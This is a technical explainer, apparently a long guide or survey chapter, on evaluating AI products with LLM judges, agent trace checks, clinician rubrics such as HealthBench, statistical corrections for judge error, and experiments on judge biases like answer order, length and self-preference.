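The combination did best on all three measures, which supports using judges and people together, but the evidence is thin. The study reports no significance tests, and its percentages fit a sample as small as 78 conversations. In a sample that size, the combined review would have got only five more right than the judge alone. The figures also imply that the agent completed only a third of its tasks, so someone who marked every conversation as a failure would have been right 67% of the time, almost as often as the human reviewers.

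### Checking how an agent got there

Some of these products are agents, which decide for themselves which tools to call and in what order. An agent can reach a correct answer by a bad route, so Girme and colleagues recommend checks at three levels. Applied to the shop's refund assistant, they might look like this:

| Level | Question | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Step | Was this tool call or piece of reasoning right? | The agent looked up the correct order |
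| Trajectory | Was the whole path reasonable and efficient? | It verified the customer's identity before paying, and searched the policy once instead of five times |
| Session | Did the person achieve their goal? | The customer received the right amount |

Suppose the agent quotes the 15% fee without looking up the policy. The session check passes because the fee is correct. If a trajectory check requires the lookup, it fails, and the team learns that the agent may keep quoting 15% after the shop changes its fee.

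These checks rely on detailed logs. An agent's trace is a tree of records called spans, which hold the inputs and outputs of the agent, its tools and any sub-agents. Code can rebuild this tree from the log and test whether the identity check came before the payment. It can also grade one sub-agent's branch separately. This would help teams like those van der Maden and colleagues interviewed, who often couldn't tell which part of a product had caused a failure.

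Session checks should examine what happened as well as what the agent wrote. In an example from Anthropic's guide, an agent says it has booked a flight, and the test is whether the reservation exists in the database. Anthropic also recommends running each task several times, because an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts has only a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row.

Rigid checks can also fail an agent that finds a good solution. Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in a public benchmark because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better result than the expected solution. It therefore seems sensible to require only the steps that matter in themselves, such as verifying identity, and let the agent choose the rest.

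Saberidokht reports that Airbnb had tested the language detection, preprocessing, model and serving software separately, but the combined system could still behave unexpectedly. For example, the preprocessing sometimes cut off a field that the model needed. The engineers now run a small set of inputs through the entire production path before each release. They weight the set towards common traffic but include extra cases from rarer languages and past incidents.

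### Do the suites repay their cost?

Husain and Shankar say that error analysis and evaluation have taken up 60–80% of development time on their projects. According to a podcast episode with the pair on Lenny's Newsletter, upkeep can take just 30 minutes a week after the initial setup. Some successful teams have put off that setup.

The best-known example is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to Anthropic, the team began with quick changes based on feedback from employees and outside users, then added automated evaluations, first for narrow areas such as concision and file edits. Employees still try new features before customers do. The software developer Simon Willison reported in July 2026 that the team releases only features that employees keep using. This testing, known as dogfooding, can show whether people want a feature, which a rubric for its outputs can't.

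Other teams rely on A/B tests, in which some users get the new version, others keep the old one, and the team compares how they behave. An A/B test measures real use, so the team doesn't have to predict what users will ask. Kiriti Badam, whom Steve cites as someone less enthusiastic about evaluation suites, argues that it is very hard to build a test set that covers everything customers will do. But Badam doesn't want teams to abandon tests, and calls the choice between testing and monitoring a false one.

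A/B tests need a lot of traffic. To reliably detect a rise in successful conversations from 90% to 91%, a team needs about 13,500 users in each group. If the new version is worse, half of the users in the test get it.

Steve points out that dogfooding suits coding agents unusually well because their builders use them all day and can easily check whether the code works. Doctors don't try out unfinished clinical tools between patients. A team building an insurance or medical product may not learn of a mistake until it has cost somebody money or delayed a treatment. Claude Code's success is therefore weak evidence that such a team can do without an evaluation suite.

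Advocates of evaluation also argue that small changes have unpredictable effects. At the file-storage company Dropbox, a tweak to one stage of an AI product could turn a perfect answer into a false one, according to *A practical blueprint for evaluating conversational AI at scale* (Kulkarni, Bhatawdekar and Garcia, 2025), which concludes that evaluation matters as much as training the model. Anthropic says that teams with an evaluation suite can adopt a new model in days, while those without one face weeks of testing. To limit the initial work, *we iterate on models we can iterate on evals too*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, suggests starting with about five examples and a rough metric and improving them over time.

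Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026, even though the team had an evaluation suite and Anthropic's own staff used the tool.

| Change | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March: less reasoning by default | Evaluations showed slightly lower quality and much shorter waits | Users found it less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April |
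| 26 March: clear old reasoning from idle sessions | A bug got past code reviews, automated tests and dogfooding | Claude became forgetful and repetitive until a fix on 10 April |
| 16 April: a prompt instruction limiting the length of replies | Weeks of internal testing and a set of evaluations showed no regression | A broader set showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic reversed the change on 20 April |

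Users' complaints revealed these problems, which supports the sceptics. But the complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback at first, and Anthropic needed a broader evaluation suite to trace part of the damage to one prompt instruction. For the March change to reasoning, the evaluations had measured the loss of quality correctly, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind. Anthropic responded by strengthening both approaches. More staff will use the exact public version, and every change to Claude Code's system prompt will go through a broad suite of evaluations.

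An evaluation suite can also be a waste of effort. Steve describes teams that ran one for a year and never changed a decision because of it, and suggests two quick checks. A team can reintroduce a bug it has already fixed and see whether the score falls, or try to name the last release it held back or prompt it reverted because of a result. Yan, who favours evaluation-driven development, also warns that automated judges can't make up for a team's failure to read outputs and customer feedback.

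### What teams do in practice

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed practitioners about 86 agents in live or pilot use and interviewed 20 teams, between April and November 2025. Of the 31 people who answered the survey question on evaluation methods, 74% used human review, 52% used LLM judges and 42% used rule-based checks. The paper's abstract says that 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation", but respondents could choose several methods, so the figure doesn't show how many relied mainly on human review. With only 31 responses, even a random sample would put the share using LLM judges anywhere from about 35% to 68%, and many of the respondents came through the researchers' own events and networks.

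Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no curated set of tasks with expected outputs and relied instead on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. Some found a test set hard to build because they worked in regulated fields without public data, where collecting and labelling examples took months. Others customised their product so heavily for each client that no standard set would fit. All the interviewed teams that used LLM judges combined them with human review. Experts checked the cases where the judge's confidence score was low, and the teams also sampled some high-confidence cases at random.

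Informal testing was also common among the 19 practitioners whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed in early 2025. Twelve began with "vibe checks", trying the product and forming an impression, and 17 collected feedback from users. Only three actively used LLM judges. Vibe checks can be careful. One designer of a creative-writing assistant ran the same prompts for different characters, asked whether each line sounded like a real person speaking, and recorded marks out of ten in a large spreadsheet. Van der Maden and colleagues also summarise an earlier study at Microsoft, which found that only 36.3% of teams had proper evaluation mechanisms.

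These figures may already be out of date. In August 2026, Steve wrote that serious AI products without an evaluation suite had become uncommon, though that is one writer's impression and not a survey.

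## Clinicians' judgements compared with LLM judges

Developers of a medical product usually can't tell good clinical advice from bad by trying the product themselves, and clinicians' time is expensive, so an LLM judge that graded like a clinician would be very useful. Researchers have tested how closely LLM judges match clinicians, first by asking for overall preferences and later with detailed rubrics.

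### Dietitians, psychologists and GPT-4 in 2024

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, recruited ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. The researchers wrote 25 requests for each field, on subjects such as food allergies and anxiety, and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo answer them. The experts saw the two answers to each request in random order and chose the better one. They also answered two narrower questions about each pair, such as which answer was more accurate, and explained every choice. GPT-4, as the judge, answered the same questions. Later, ten lay people per field also chose the better answers.

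| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and the experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 told to act as an expert, and the experts | 68% | 64% |
| The experts with each other | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 and lay people | 80% | 80% |

Guessing would give 50% agreement, so GPT-4 got roughly halfway from guessing to the level at which experts agreed with each other. The abstract reports only the second row, where GPT-4 does slightly better. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert added four points, but each field had only 25 requests, so four points is equivalent to one request. The results for the narrower questions are even less reliable. On clarity in mental health, the expert role cut agreement from 70% to 40%, but only about ten requests in each field included a question about clarity.

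The experts' written reasons show that they looked for harm first. One psychologist rejected an answer that gave the reader a probable diagnosis from a couple of vague symptoms, comparing it to patients who arrive with a diagnosis from "Dr. Google". GPT-4 often missed such problems and repeated details from the answer instead. It also tended to treat longer answers as clearer, while the experts wanted short, plain ones. One psychologist pointed out that extra information might give a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder something new to worry about. GPT-4 and the experts agreed more about tone and about sending people to a professional.

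GPT-4 explained each choice only after making it, so its explanations may not describe how it chose. Szymanski and colleagues suspect that it agreed with lay people because lay people gave most of the feedback used to train it. The 80% agreement fits that idea, but the study didn't test it.

These percentages are out of date. GPT-4 is several generations old, and it was asked only which answer was better, without a rubric. A team could put most of the experts' objections into a rubric, for example by failing any answer that diagnoses from vague symptoms. OpenAI's HealthBench, published in May 2025, does this on a large scale.

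### HealthBench's weighted criteria

HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations, each ending where the model has to reply. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a later benchmark, reports that 262 physicians wrote the rubrics, which contain 48,562 criteria in total and a median of 11 per conversation. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, says the physicians came from 60 countries.

A physician writes criteria for replies to a specific conversation and gives each one between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for things a reply should avoid. The criteria cover accuracy, completeness, communication, following instructions, and awareness of context, which includes asking for missing information. A judge then decides whether the reply meets each criterion.

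Suppose a parent writes that her six-week-old baby has a temperature of 38.5°C and asks how much paracetamol to give. A physician might write the five criteria below for judging replies. Reply A is friendly and thorough but suggests waiting, while reply B is curt and technical but tells her to have the baby seen urgently.

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that a doctor must see the baby urgently | +10 | Not met | Met |
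| Lists warning signs, such as poor feeding | +5 | Met | Not met |
| Asks about other symptoms | +3 | Met | Not met |
| Uses words a worried parent can follow | +2 | Met | Not met |
| Suggests waiting at home to see if the fever passes | −8 | Met | Not met |
| Points earned | | 2 | 10 |
| Score | | 0.10 | 0.50 |

A reply's score is the points it earns divided by the maximum possible, which is the sum of the positive points, here 20. Reply B scores five times as much as reply A, although B meets only one of the four desirable criteria and A meets three. A reply that only suggested waiting would score −8/20, or −0.40. HealthBench averages the scores over all conversations and sets a negative average to zero.

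Weights address a weakness of SPADE's formula, which counted every failure equally. They also make some of the judge's mistakes affect the score much more than others. If the judge overlooked reply A's suggestion to wait, A would get 10 points and tie with B, whereas if it overlooked the plain wording, A would lose only two points. Negative criteria, which describe content to avoid, are common. They made up about 30% of the 41,180 criteria in *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study that applied HealthBench's rubrics to Google's AI-written search summaries.

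*EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) reports that penalties for unsupported additions account for most of the difference between the leading models in two industry benchmarks, one on pathology reports and one on clinical-trial documents. The ranking therefore depends partly on how many points the rubric's writers chose to deduct. A team that uses weights could try a few other reasonable sets and check whether the same version of its product still scores highest.

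Criteria written for one conversation can be very specific, so the judge needs less medical knowledge. If a parent asks about a six-week-old with a fever, the judge only has to check whether the reply said to get the baby seen urgently, without working out that a fever is dangerous at that age. The same rubric wouldn't work if the child were two years old. A product team can write rubrics like these for its stored test cases, but it needs more general criteria to check live traffic.

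### Is the judge as good as a physician?

HealthBench's standard judge is GPT-4.1. OpenAI compared it with physicians on 29,511 questions of whether a reply met a criterion, with two to five physicians answering each one. The measure was macro F1, on which guessing scores about 0.5. Later studies repeated the comparison on a sample and with a newer judge:

| Judge | Judge against physicians | Physicians against each other |
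|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, reported in HealthBench | 0.709 | Close to the judge's score |
| GPT-4.1, 3,000 examples, in *Does the Citation Matter?* | 0.707 | 0.681 |
| Gemma-4-31B, in *MeditronFO* (2026) | 0.698 | 0.672 |

*MeditronFO*, which describes a way of building medical models that outsiders can audit, gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.692 to 0.705 for Gemma's score. Gemma therefore matched physicians' labels slightly better than another physician did, and so did GPT-4.1.

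The comparison favours whoever gives the typical answer, so it doesn't show that either model is a better judge than a physician. Suppose two physicians say a reply meets a criterion and a third says it doesn't. A model that sides with the majority matches two of the three labels. Each physician is compared only with the other two, so the two in the majority each match one label out of two and the third matches none, an average of one in three. The model still scores higher if the third physician noticed something the others missed.

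A macro F1 of about 0.7 is also modest in itself. The physicians often disagreed even though they saw the same reply and criterion. Some may have been careless, and others may have read the criterion differently.

The check also covered only HealthBench's consensus criteria, which are general and apply to many conversations. It is therefore only indirect evidence of how well LLM judges grade the criteria that physicians wrote for a single conversation. Those may be easier to grade, since "mentions the 38°C threshold" leaves less to interpret than "communicates clearly".

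Two judges can agree with physicians about equally well and still give different scores. The *MeditronFO* team graded the open model gpt-oss-120b and compared its results with those OpenAI had published using GPT-4.1 as the judge. On the consensus criteria, the team's judge gave scores 6.4 points lower. On the full benchmark, it gave the model a higher score at low reasoning effort than OpenAI had reported at high effort. No single adjustment can correct for differences in both directions, so *MeditronFO* compares models only when the same judge has graded them. A company that measures its health assistant with a newer judge shouldn't compare the result with published HealthBench scores.

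### Newer medical benchmarks

Newer benchmarks keep the physicians' rubrics but change how the judge uses them. *ClinConsensus* has 2,500 Chinese cases with exactly 30 criteria each, and about 60% of the cases are written for professionals instead of patients. It uses two judges, GPT-5.1 and a small Qwen model trained under physicians' supervision. MedHELM, which covers 121 tasks that clinicians have validated, uses a panel of models. *EvidenceAgentBench* reports that the panel's agreement with clinicians was 0.47 on an intraclass correlation, compared with 0.43 between clinicians. The pattern is much the same in HealthBench, where the judge's agreement with physicians was also slightly higher than the low agreement between physicians.

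*RubricsTree*, the benchmark for health assistants that replaced overall scores with yes-or-no criteria, had a kappa of 0.787 with six clinical experts, up from 0.431 for the older method. Its kappa reached 1.000 on questions about health data. None of the six experts had helped to write the criteria, which makes the result more convincing. Agreement probably improved because narrow questions leave less room for interpretation. The figures aren't directly comparable with HealthBench's, because the measures and the experts are different.

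Some benchmarks are published before anyone has compared their LLM judges with clinicians. *EvidenceAgentBench*, from November 2026, tests how well AI agents summarise clinical evidence. Its author drafted the rubrics and plans to have physicians grade the same 52 answers as the judges. Until that is done, the scores measure how well agents meet one person's criteria.

### When more than one label is reasonable

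Calibration assumes that each output has a correct label for the judge to match. That assumption holds when physicians disagree because one of them misread the reply, and rereading it will resolve the disagreement. But sometimes both answers are defensible. For example, if the criterion is "advises prompt medical attention" and the reply says "see your doctor if this hasn't improved in two days", physicians can reasonably disagree about whether two days counts as prompt.

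*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens in such cases when raters have to pick one answer.

Imagine ten physicians grading the two-day reply. Four think only "met" is reasonable, two think only "not met" is, and four would accept either. With a forced choice, the last four have to pick a side:

| What the four undecided physicians pick | Met | Not met | Majority label |
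|---|---|---|---|
| "Met" | 8 | 2 | Met |
| "Not met", to be safe | 4 | 6 | Not met |

The majority label flips even though no physician has changed their mind about the reply. If unsure physicians choose "not met" and the judge chooses "met", the golden set counts the judge's answer as an error, even though eight of the ten physicians find it reasonable. If a developer then revises the prompt until the judge says "not met", the judge has been taught to copy how physicians choose when they are unsure, which may have little to do with medicine. The forced choices alone can't reveal this problem, because different mixes of firm and undecided physicians can produce the same counts.

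This can lead a team to choose the wrong judge. On 11 rating tasks with nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that the usual validation method selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected by a method that allows for several reasonable answers. (The 34% reported for toxic comments came from an earlier version of the paper, with five models.)

That earlier version also includes simulations that help with planning. In them, when each item had only one rating, the decision to allow or block an output differed from the whole rater population's decision on about 30% of items. Going from one rating to three improved the choice of judge more than any other change Guerdan and colleagues tried. Adding an option such as "maybe" helped nearly as much, and one rating per item with that option did as well as three without it. Real raters may not behave like simulated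 ones, but adding an option costs much less than hiring two more physicians.

Once a team has several physicians' views on a reply, it has to decide how many must object for the reply to fail. A majority is probably enough for tone, but the team might fail any reply that two physicians in ten consider dangerous. These thresholds are a policy decision, and the team should test the LLM judge against the policy it will apply.

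### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's errors

Even with labels everyone accepts, the pass rate that a judge reports is usually off, because the judge passes some bad outputs and fails some good ones. A team that knows how often this happens can correct for it. Let p be the pass rate the judge reports and g the true one. The formula from the first section links them:

p = TPR × g + (1 − TNR) × (1 − g)

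Collecting the terms that contain g gives

p = (1 − TNR) + (TPR + TNR − 1) × g

and solving for g gives the correction:

g = (p + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges.

Suppose a judge passes 80% of a health assistant's replies, with a TPR of 0.95 and a TNR of 0.50. The true pass rate is (0.80 + 0.50 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.50 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.45, or about 67%. Of 1,000 replies, about 667 are good and 333 are bad. The judge passes about 633 of the good ones and 167 of the bad ones, for a total of 800, which matches its 80% pass rate.

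This judge's raw pass rate is too high when a product's true pass rate is below about 91%. Above that, the raw rate is too low, because there are so few bad replies that the judge's wrong rejections outnumber its wrong acceptances. In general, the two errors cancel when the true pass rate is g = (1 − TNR) / (2 − TPR − TNR).

The team doesn't know the TPR and TNR exactly, though. It estimates them from a golden set, and any error in those estimates carries over into the corrected rate. If the judge has graded n outputs, and the golden set contains m₁ good outputs and m₀ bad ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

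[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − g)² × TNR(1 − TNR)/m₀ + g² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR + TNR − 1)²

The first term is the uncertainty from the judge's sample, and the other two come from the golden set. The team can easily shrink the first term by running the judge on more outputs, but only more expert labels will shrink the others. For this judge, TPR + TNR − 1 is 0.45, so dividing by its square at the end multiplies all three terms, and therefore the variance, by nearly five.

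With 1,000 judged replies and a true rate of 67%, the 95% intervals come out as follows:

| Judge's TNR | Golden set | Interval for the true pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 40 good, 40 bad | 50% to 83% |
| 0.50 | 400 good, 400 bad | 59% to 74% |
| 0.90 | 40 good, 40 bad | 59% to 74% |

Improving the judge's TNR from 0.50 to 0.90 therefore narrows the interval as much as collecting ten times as many labels. The usual interval around the raw rate looks much better, at 78% to 82%, but it ignores the judge's errors and doesn't contain the true rate at all. Lee and colleagues found the same in simulations with a somewhat better judge. The interval around the raw rate almost always missed the truth, while the corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time. (Their version of the formula includes small adjustments for small samples.)

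They also tested the correction with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, using votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. The correction reduced the bias for all six models evaluated, but the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to separate models that are close in quality.

### When the correction fails

The formula breaks down when TPR + TNR is close to 1, because the judge then passes bad outputs about as often as good ones and its verdicts carry almost no information. A judge that passes everything has a TPR of 1 and a TNR of 0, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero. A weak judge can also produce a negative corrected pass rate, which is impossible. If the judge with a TNR of 0.50 passed 45% of outputs, the corrected rate would be −11%. Lee and colleagues set such values to zero, but a team that gets one should probably suspect its estimates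 of TPR and TNR.

The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on new outputs as on the golden set. The share of bad outputs can differ between the two, so teams can still collect extra failures for the golden set, as they often do. But the correction can be inaccurate if the new outputs are harder to judge.

Suppose the health assistant's new version is no better than the old one but writes more confidently, so the judge catches only 30% of bad replies instead of 50%. The true pass rate is still 67%, but the judge's reported rate rises from 80% to 87%. Correcting the new rate with the old TNR gives 81%. The correction therefore increases the false improvement from 7 points to 15.

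Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that a judge's error rates can differ between the models it grades. Two judges graded answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a demanding multiple-choice test. In biology, TPR + TNR − 1 for the judge Mistral Large was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. A correction based on one model's labels could then show, with apparent confidence, that the better model was worse. In mathematics, the judges' error rates were much more similar for the two models, and the correction worked better.

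Fiedler therefore recommends labelling some outputs from each model and checking whether TPR + TNR − 1 differs between the models before using one set of rates for both. For a product team, that means asking the expert to label some outputs from both the old and new versions. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes another option, an estimation method that can use different error rates for different kinds of output.

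Disagreement among physicians also complicates this correction. Lee and colleagues assume that the human labels are correct or that the team has a rule for resolving disputes. If a team measures TPR and TNR against one physician who sometimes makes mistakes, the formula counts those mistakes as the judge's errors. For a reply like the one about two days, there may be no correct verdict. The corrected rate then estimates how often that physician, or that rule, would pass the replies.

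### How many expert labels a judge can save

A team that has to pay for expert labels anyway could use them to estimate the pass rate directly, without a judge. In the example above, this would have given a more precise estimate. If an expert grades 80 randomly chosen replies and passes two thirds of them, the 95% interval is 56% to 77%, compared with 50% to 83% from using the same number of labels to correct the judge.

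Lee and colleagues calculate that a corrected judge with equal TPR and TNR does better only if both are above about 0.85, however many outputs it grades. With both at 0.90, it does better only when the true pass rate is between 17% and 83%, so it does worse on a product that passes 90% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

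A team can also combine the two sources. Prediction-powered inference starts from the expert's pass rate on a random sample and uses the judge to adjust for chance differences between the sample and the full set of replies. If the judge passes 85% of the replies in the sample but only 80% of all replies, the sample was probably slightly better than the full set, so the method lowers the expert's figure. For the 80 random labels, this narrows the interval slightly, to 58% to 76%. The labelled replies must be a random sample, because a golden set to which the team has added extra failures would bias the result. The correction formula is better suited to such a set.

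How much could a cleverer method save? Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that there is a ceiling. For pass/fail verdicts and a random sample of labels, no unbiased method beats prediction-powered inference at its best setting. Its benefit depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the expert's labels. At most, the judge makes each expert label worth

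1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels. For the judge in the example, ρ² is 0.28, so 100 labels do the work of at most 139.

They then show that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 if the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model is right. Under these conditions, **a judge can save at most half of the expert labels**, and adding more judge verdicts doesn't raise this limit.

Dorner and colleagues had new frontier models in mind, which are often better than any available judge, but many ordinary products also meet the condition. If a refund assistant is right 95% of the time and a judge agrees with the expert on 90% of its replies, the limit applies, even if the judge is a far stronger model than the assistant. High agreement also doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of labels needed. A judge that passes every reply would agree with the expert on 95% of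 them without reducing that number.

The limit rises as the judge improves. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model could make each label worth up to four. That accuracy should be easier to achieve when grading is much simpler than doing the task, and a physician's rubric can simplify grading, as with the feverish baby. In experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and on chatbot answers from MT-Bench, each label was worth less than two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's confidence instead of a plain pass or fail helped somewhat.

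This fits a suggestion by Szymanski and colleagues that LLM judges should eliminate the worst models and experts should compare the best ones. Judges save the most labels on weak models, where the team needs the least precision.

The ceiling applies to estimating a pass rate, but judges can also help experts find bad queries. In the earlier example of 1,000 queries with 50 bad ones, a judge that was right 90% of the time rejected 140 queries, 45 of them bad. An expert who read 140 queries at random would expect to find seven bad ones.

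## Experiments on judge bias: order, length, authorship and wording

A golden set shows how often a judge disagrees with an expert, but not why. To find out, researchers change something that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as the order of two answers, and see whether the verdict changes. A team can run many of these tests without expert labels.

### The experiments of 2023 and 2024

Zheng and colleagues tested LLM judges on MT-Bench, their set of 80 questions for chatbots. To test for order bias, they had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and asked each judge to pick the better answer, showing the pair in both orders. To test for length bias, they took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list, and added the reworded list before the original one. A five-point list became a ten-point list with no new information, and a judge failed if it preferred the padded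 answer.

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Chose the first answer both times | Preferred the padded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 21 of 23 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 21 of 23 |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 2 of 23 |

The order test was hard because both answers came from the same model, and even people sometimes couldn't tell which was better. When Zheng and colleagues renamed the assistants in the prompt, Claude gave the same verdict in both orders 56.2% of the time, which suggests that part of its earlier preference was for the name "Assistant A".

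"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" couldn't determine whether judges favour their own answers. GPT-4's answers had a 10% higher win rate when GPT-4 judged them than when people did, and Claude v1's answers had a 25% higher win rate when Claude v1 judged them. But both judges also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 didn't favour its own answers.

In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) planted errors in 2,400 answers. The 22 kinds of error damaged facts, reasoning, coherence or instruction-following, and each should have lowered the grade. On average, the five LLM judges missed the drop in quality more than half the time. They did better when they had a reference answer.

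### Order

The flip rate and net position bias both measure the effect of order, but they can give very different impressions. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which swapping the answers changes the winner. Net position bias is how far the first answer's share of wins is from 50%. If a judge flips on 20 of 100 pairs and always favours the first answer when it does, the first answer wins 60% of verdicts across both orders, and the net bias is 0.10. If half of the flips favour the first answer and half the second, the net bias is zero, although the judge is just as unreliable on any one pair.

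Norman and colleagues measured net bias and flip rate on recent models. On MT-Bench, net bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Claude Opus 4.6 had almost none (0.004), but GPT-5.4 had 0.083. The median flip rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's verdict changed on 35% of pairs, though they had deliberately used answers of similar quality.

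Order still matters a lot when the answers are close. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models summarise 200 recent Guardian science articles, all to about the same length. Four judges picked the better summary in each pair, with flip rates from 24% to 53%. In seven of eight combinations of judge and prompt layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, chose the first summary in both orders on 52% of pairs when the article came before the summaries. When the article came after them, it chose the first summary both times on only 7% of pairs and the second on 26%.

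The same model can also behave differently from task to task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a net bias of only 0.041 in Norman and colleagues' test. But on SummEval, a set of news summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found that order affected Haiku's verdict in 908 comparisons, and in 794 of them Haiku chose the last summary in both orders. Order affected DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdict in only 142 comparisons. GPT-4o-mini also strongly favoured the last summary on SummEval, yet it favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026). A judge model's published bias figure is therefore a poor guide to how the model will behave with another team's prompt and outputs.

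Small models can be much more sensitive to answer order. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found inconsistent verdicts on 76% of pairs for Llama 3 8B and 25% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemma 2 reversed its verdict on 79% of pairs. Random guessing can't explain a rate that high. If a judge picks answer X with probability p each time, regardless of order, its two verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%.

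### Length

Norman and colleagues report that length bias has almost vanished. On MT-Bench, the correlation between the difference in answer length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. However, they tested only one prompt, and two later studies found that longer answers still do much better.

Zarei and colleagues found that the longer of two first-draft summaries won 74% of the time, though it was only 13 or 14 words longer on average. They then sent drafts back to the models with a word count until nearly all were within 10% of the target length. The longer summary still won 57% of the time, but it was now only about one word longer on average, so length itself can hardly explain much of its remaining advantage. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had models rank eight answers to each of 620 questions from practising physicians. Doubling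 an answer's length was associated with ranking 1.31 places higher.

Neither result proves a bias, because a longer answer may contain more useful information. The 2023 padding test rules out this explanation by adding length without new information, and GPT-4 mostly passed it. Some judges do reward length itself, however. Ansari and colleagues cite an experiment in which long clinical answers kept their high scores when paired with unrelated questions. A shop could test its own judge by taking a reply that narrowly fails, repeating the refund policy in it in different words, and checking whether the reply then passes.

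### Authorship

A model that ranks its own answers first may be biased, or its answers may be the best. Ansari and colleagues tried to find out which by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight models answered the physicians' questions, and each then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote each one. The rank columns below are derived from the published win rates and differences.

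| Model | Share of rivals its own judge ranked lower | Rank from its own judge | Average rank from the other seven | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |

All eight judges favoured their own model's answers, by 1.22 places on average. Win rates alone are a misleading measure of this bias. They make Opus look like the most biased judge and Qwen look modest, although the other judges also ranked Opus near the top, and Qwen ranked its own weak answers higher than any other judge did. The number of places gained doesn't show which judges are most biased either. The other judges already ranked Opus about second, so it couldn't have gained much more than 0.97 places.

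Hiding the models' names does little to prevent this bias. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names, the bias fell by 0.09 places, so the judges were probably responding to style or similar features. The bias was about half as large in simulated consultations with patients as on the single questions.

Awuni and colleagues show that comparing a judge's support for its own model family with its support for other families can hide or exaggerate bias. Judges from four open model families compared answers from all four, though no judge evaluated its own output. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62% support, while the other judges gave them 54.4%. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers about 50%, while the other judges gave them 42.1%. Both judges had therefore added 7.6 points for their own family, and the average across the four families was 6.7 points. The Qwen judge gave other families' answers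 46%, so comparing its support across families would suggest a 16-point bias. The same comparison would suggest almost no bias in the Yi judge, which gave all families about 50%. Both results are misleading because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest.

Text written by models from a judge's own family was also more predictable to that judge. Accounting for this predictability reduced the measured effect by 61%, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that judges favour familiar writing.

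Other recent evidence is mixed. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found that Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were modestly more lenient as judges towards models from their own family, after adjusting for each judge's strictness and each model's response quality. Zarei and colleagues found no overall self-preference in GPT-OSS-120B, the one model they used as both writer and judge.

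Comparing judges on the same answer controls for differences between answers, but it can't show which judge is right. GPT-5.6 Sol might detect strengths in its own answers that the other seven judges miss. Blinded physicians could settle this, but Ansari and colleagues haven't finished that part of their study.

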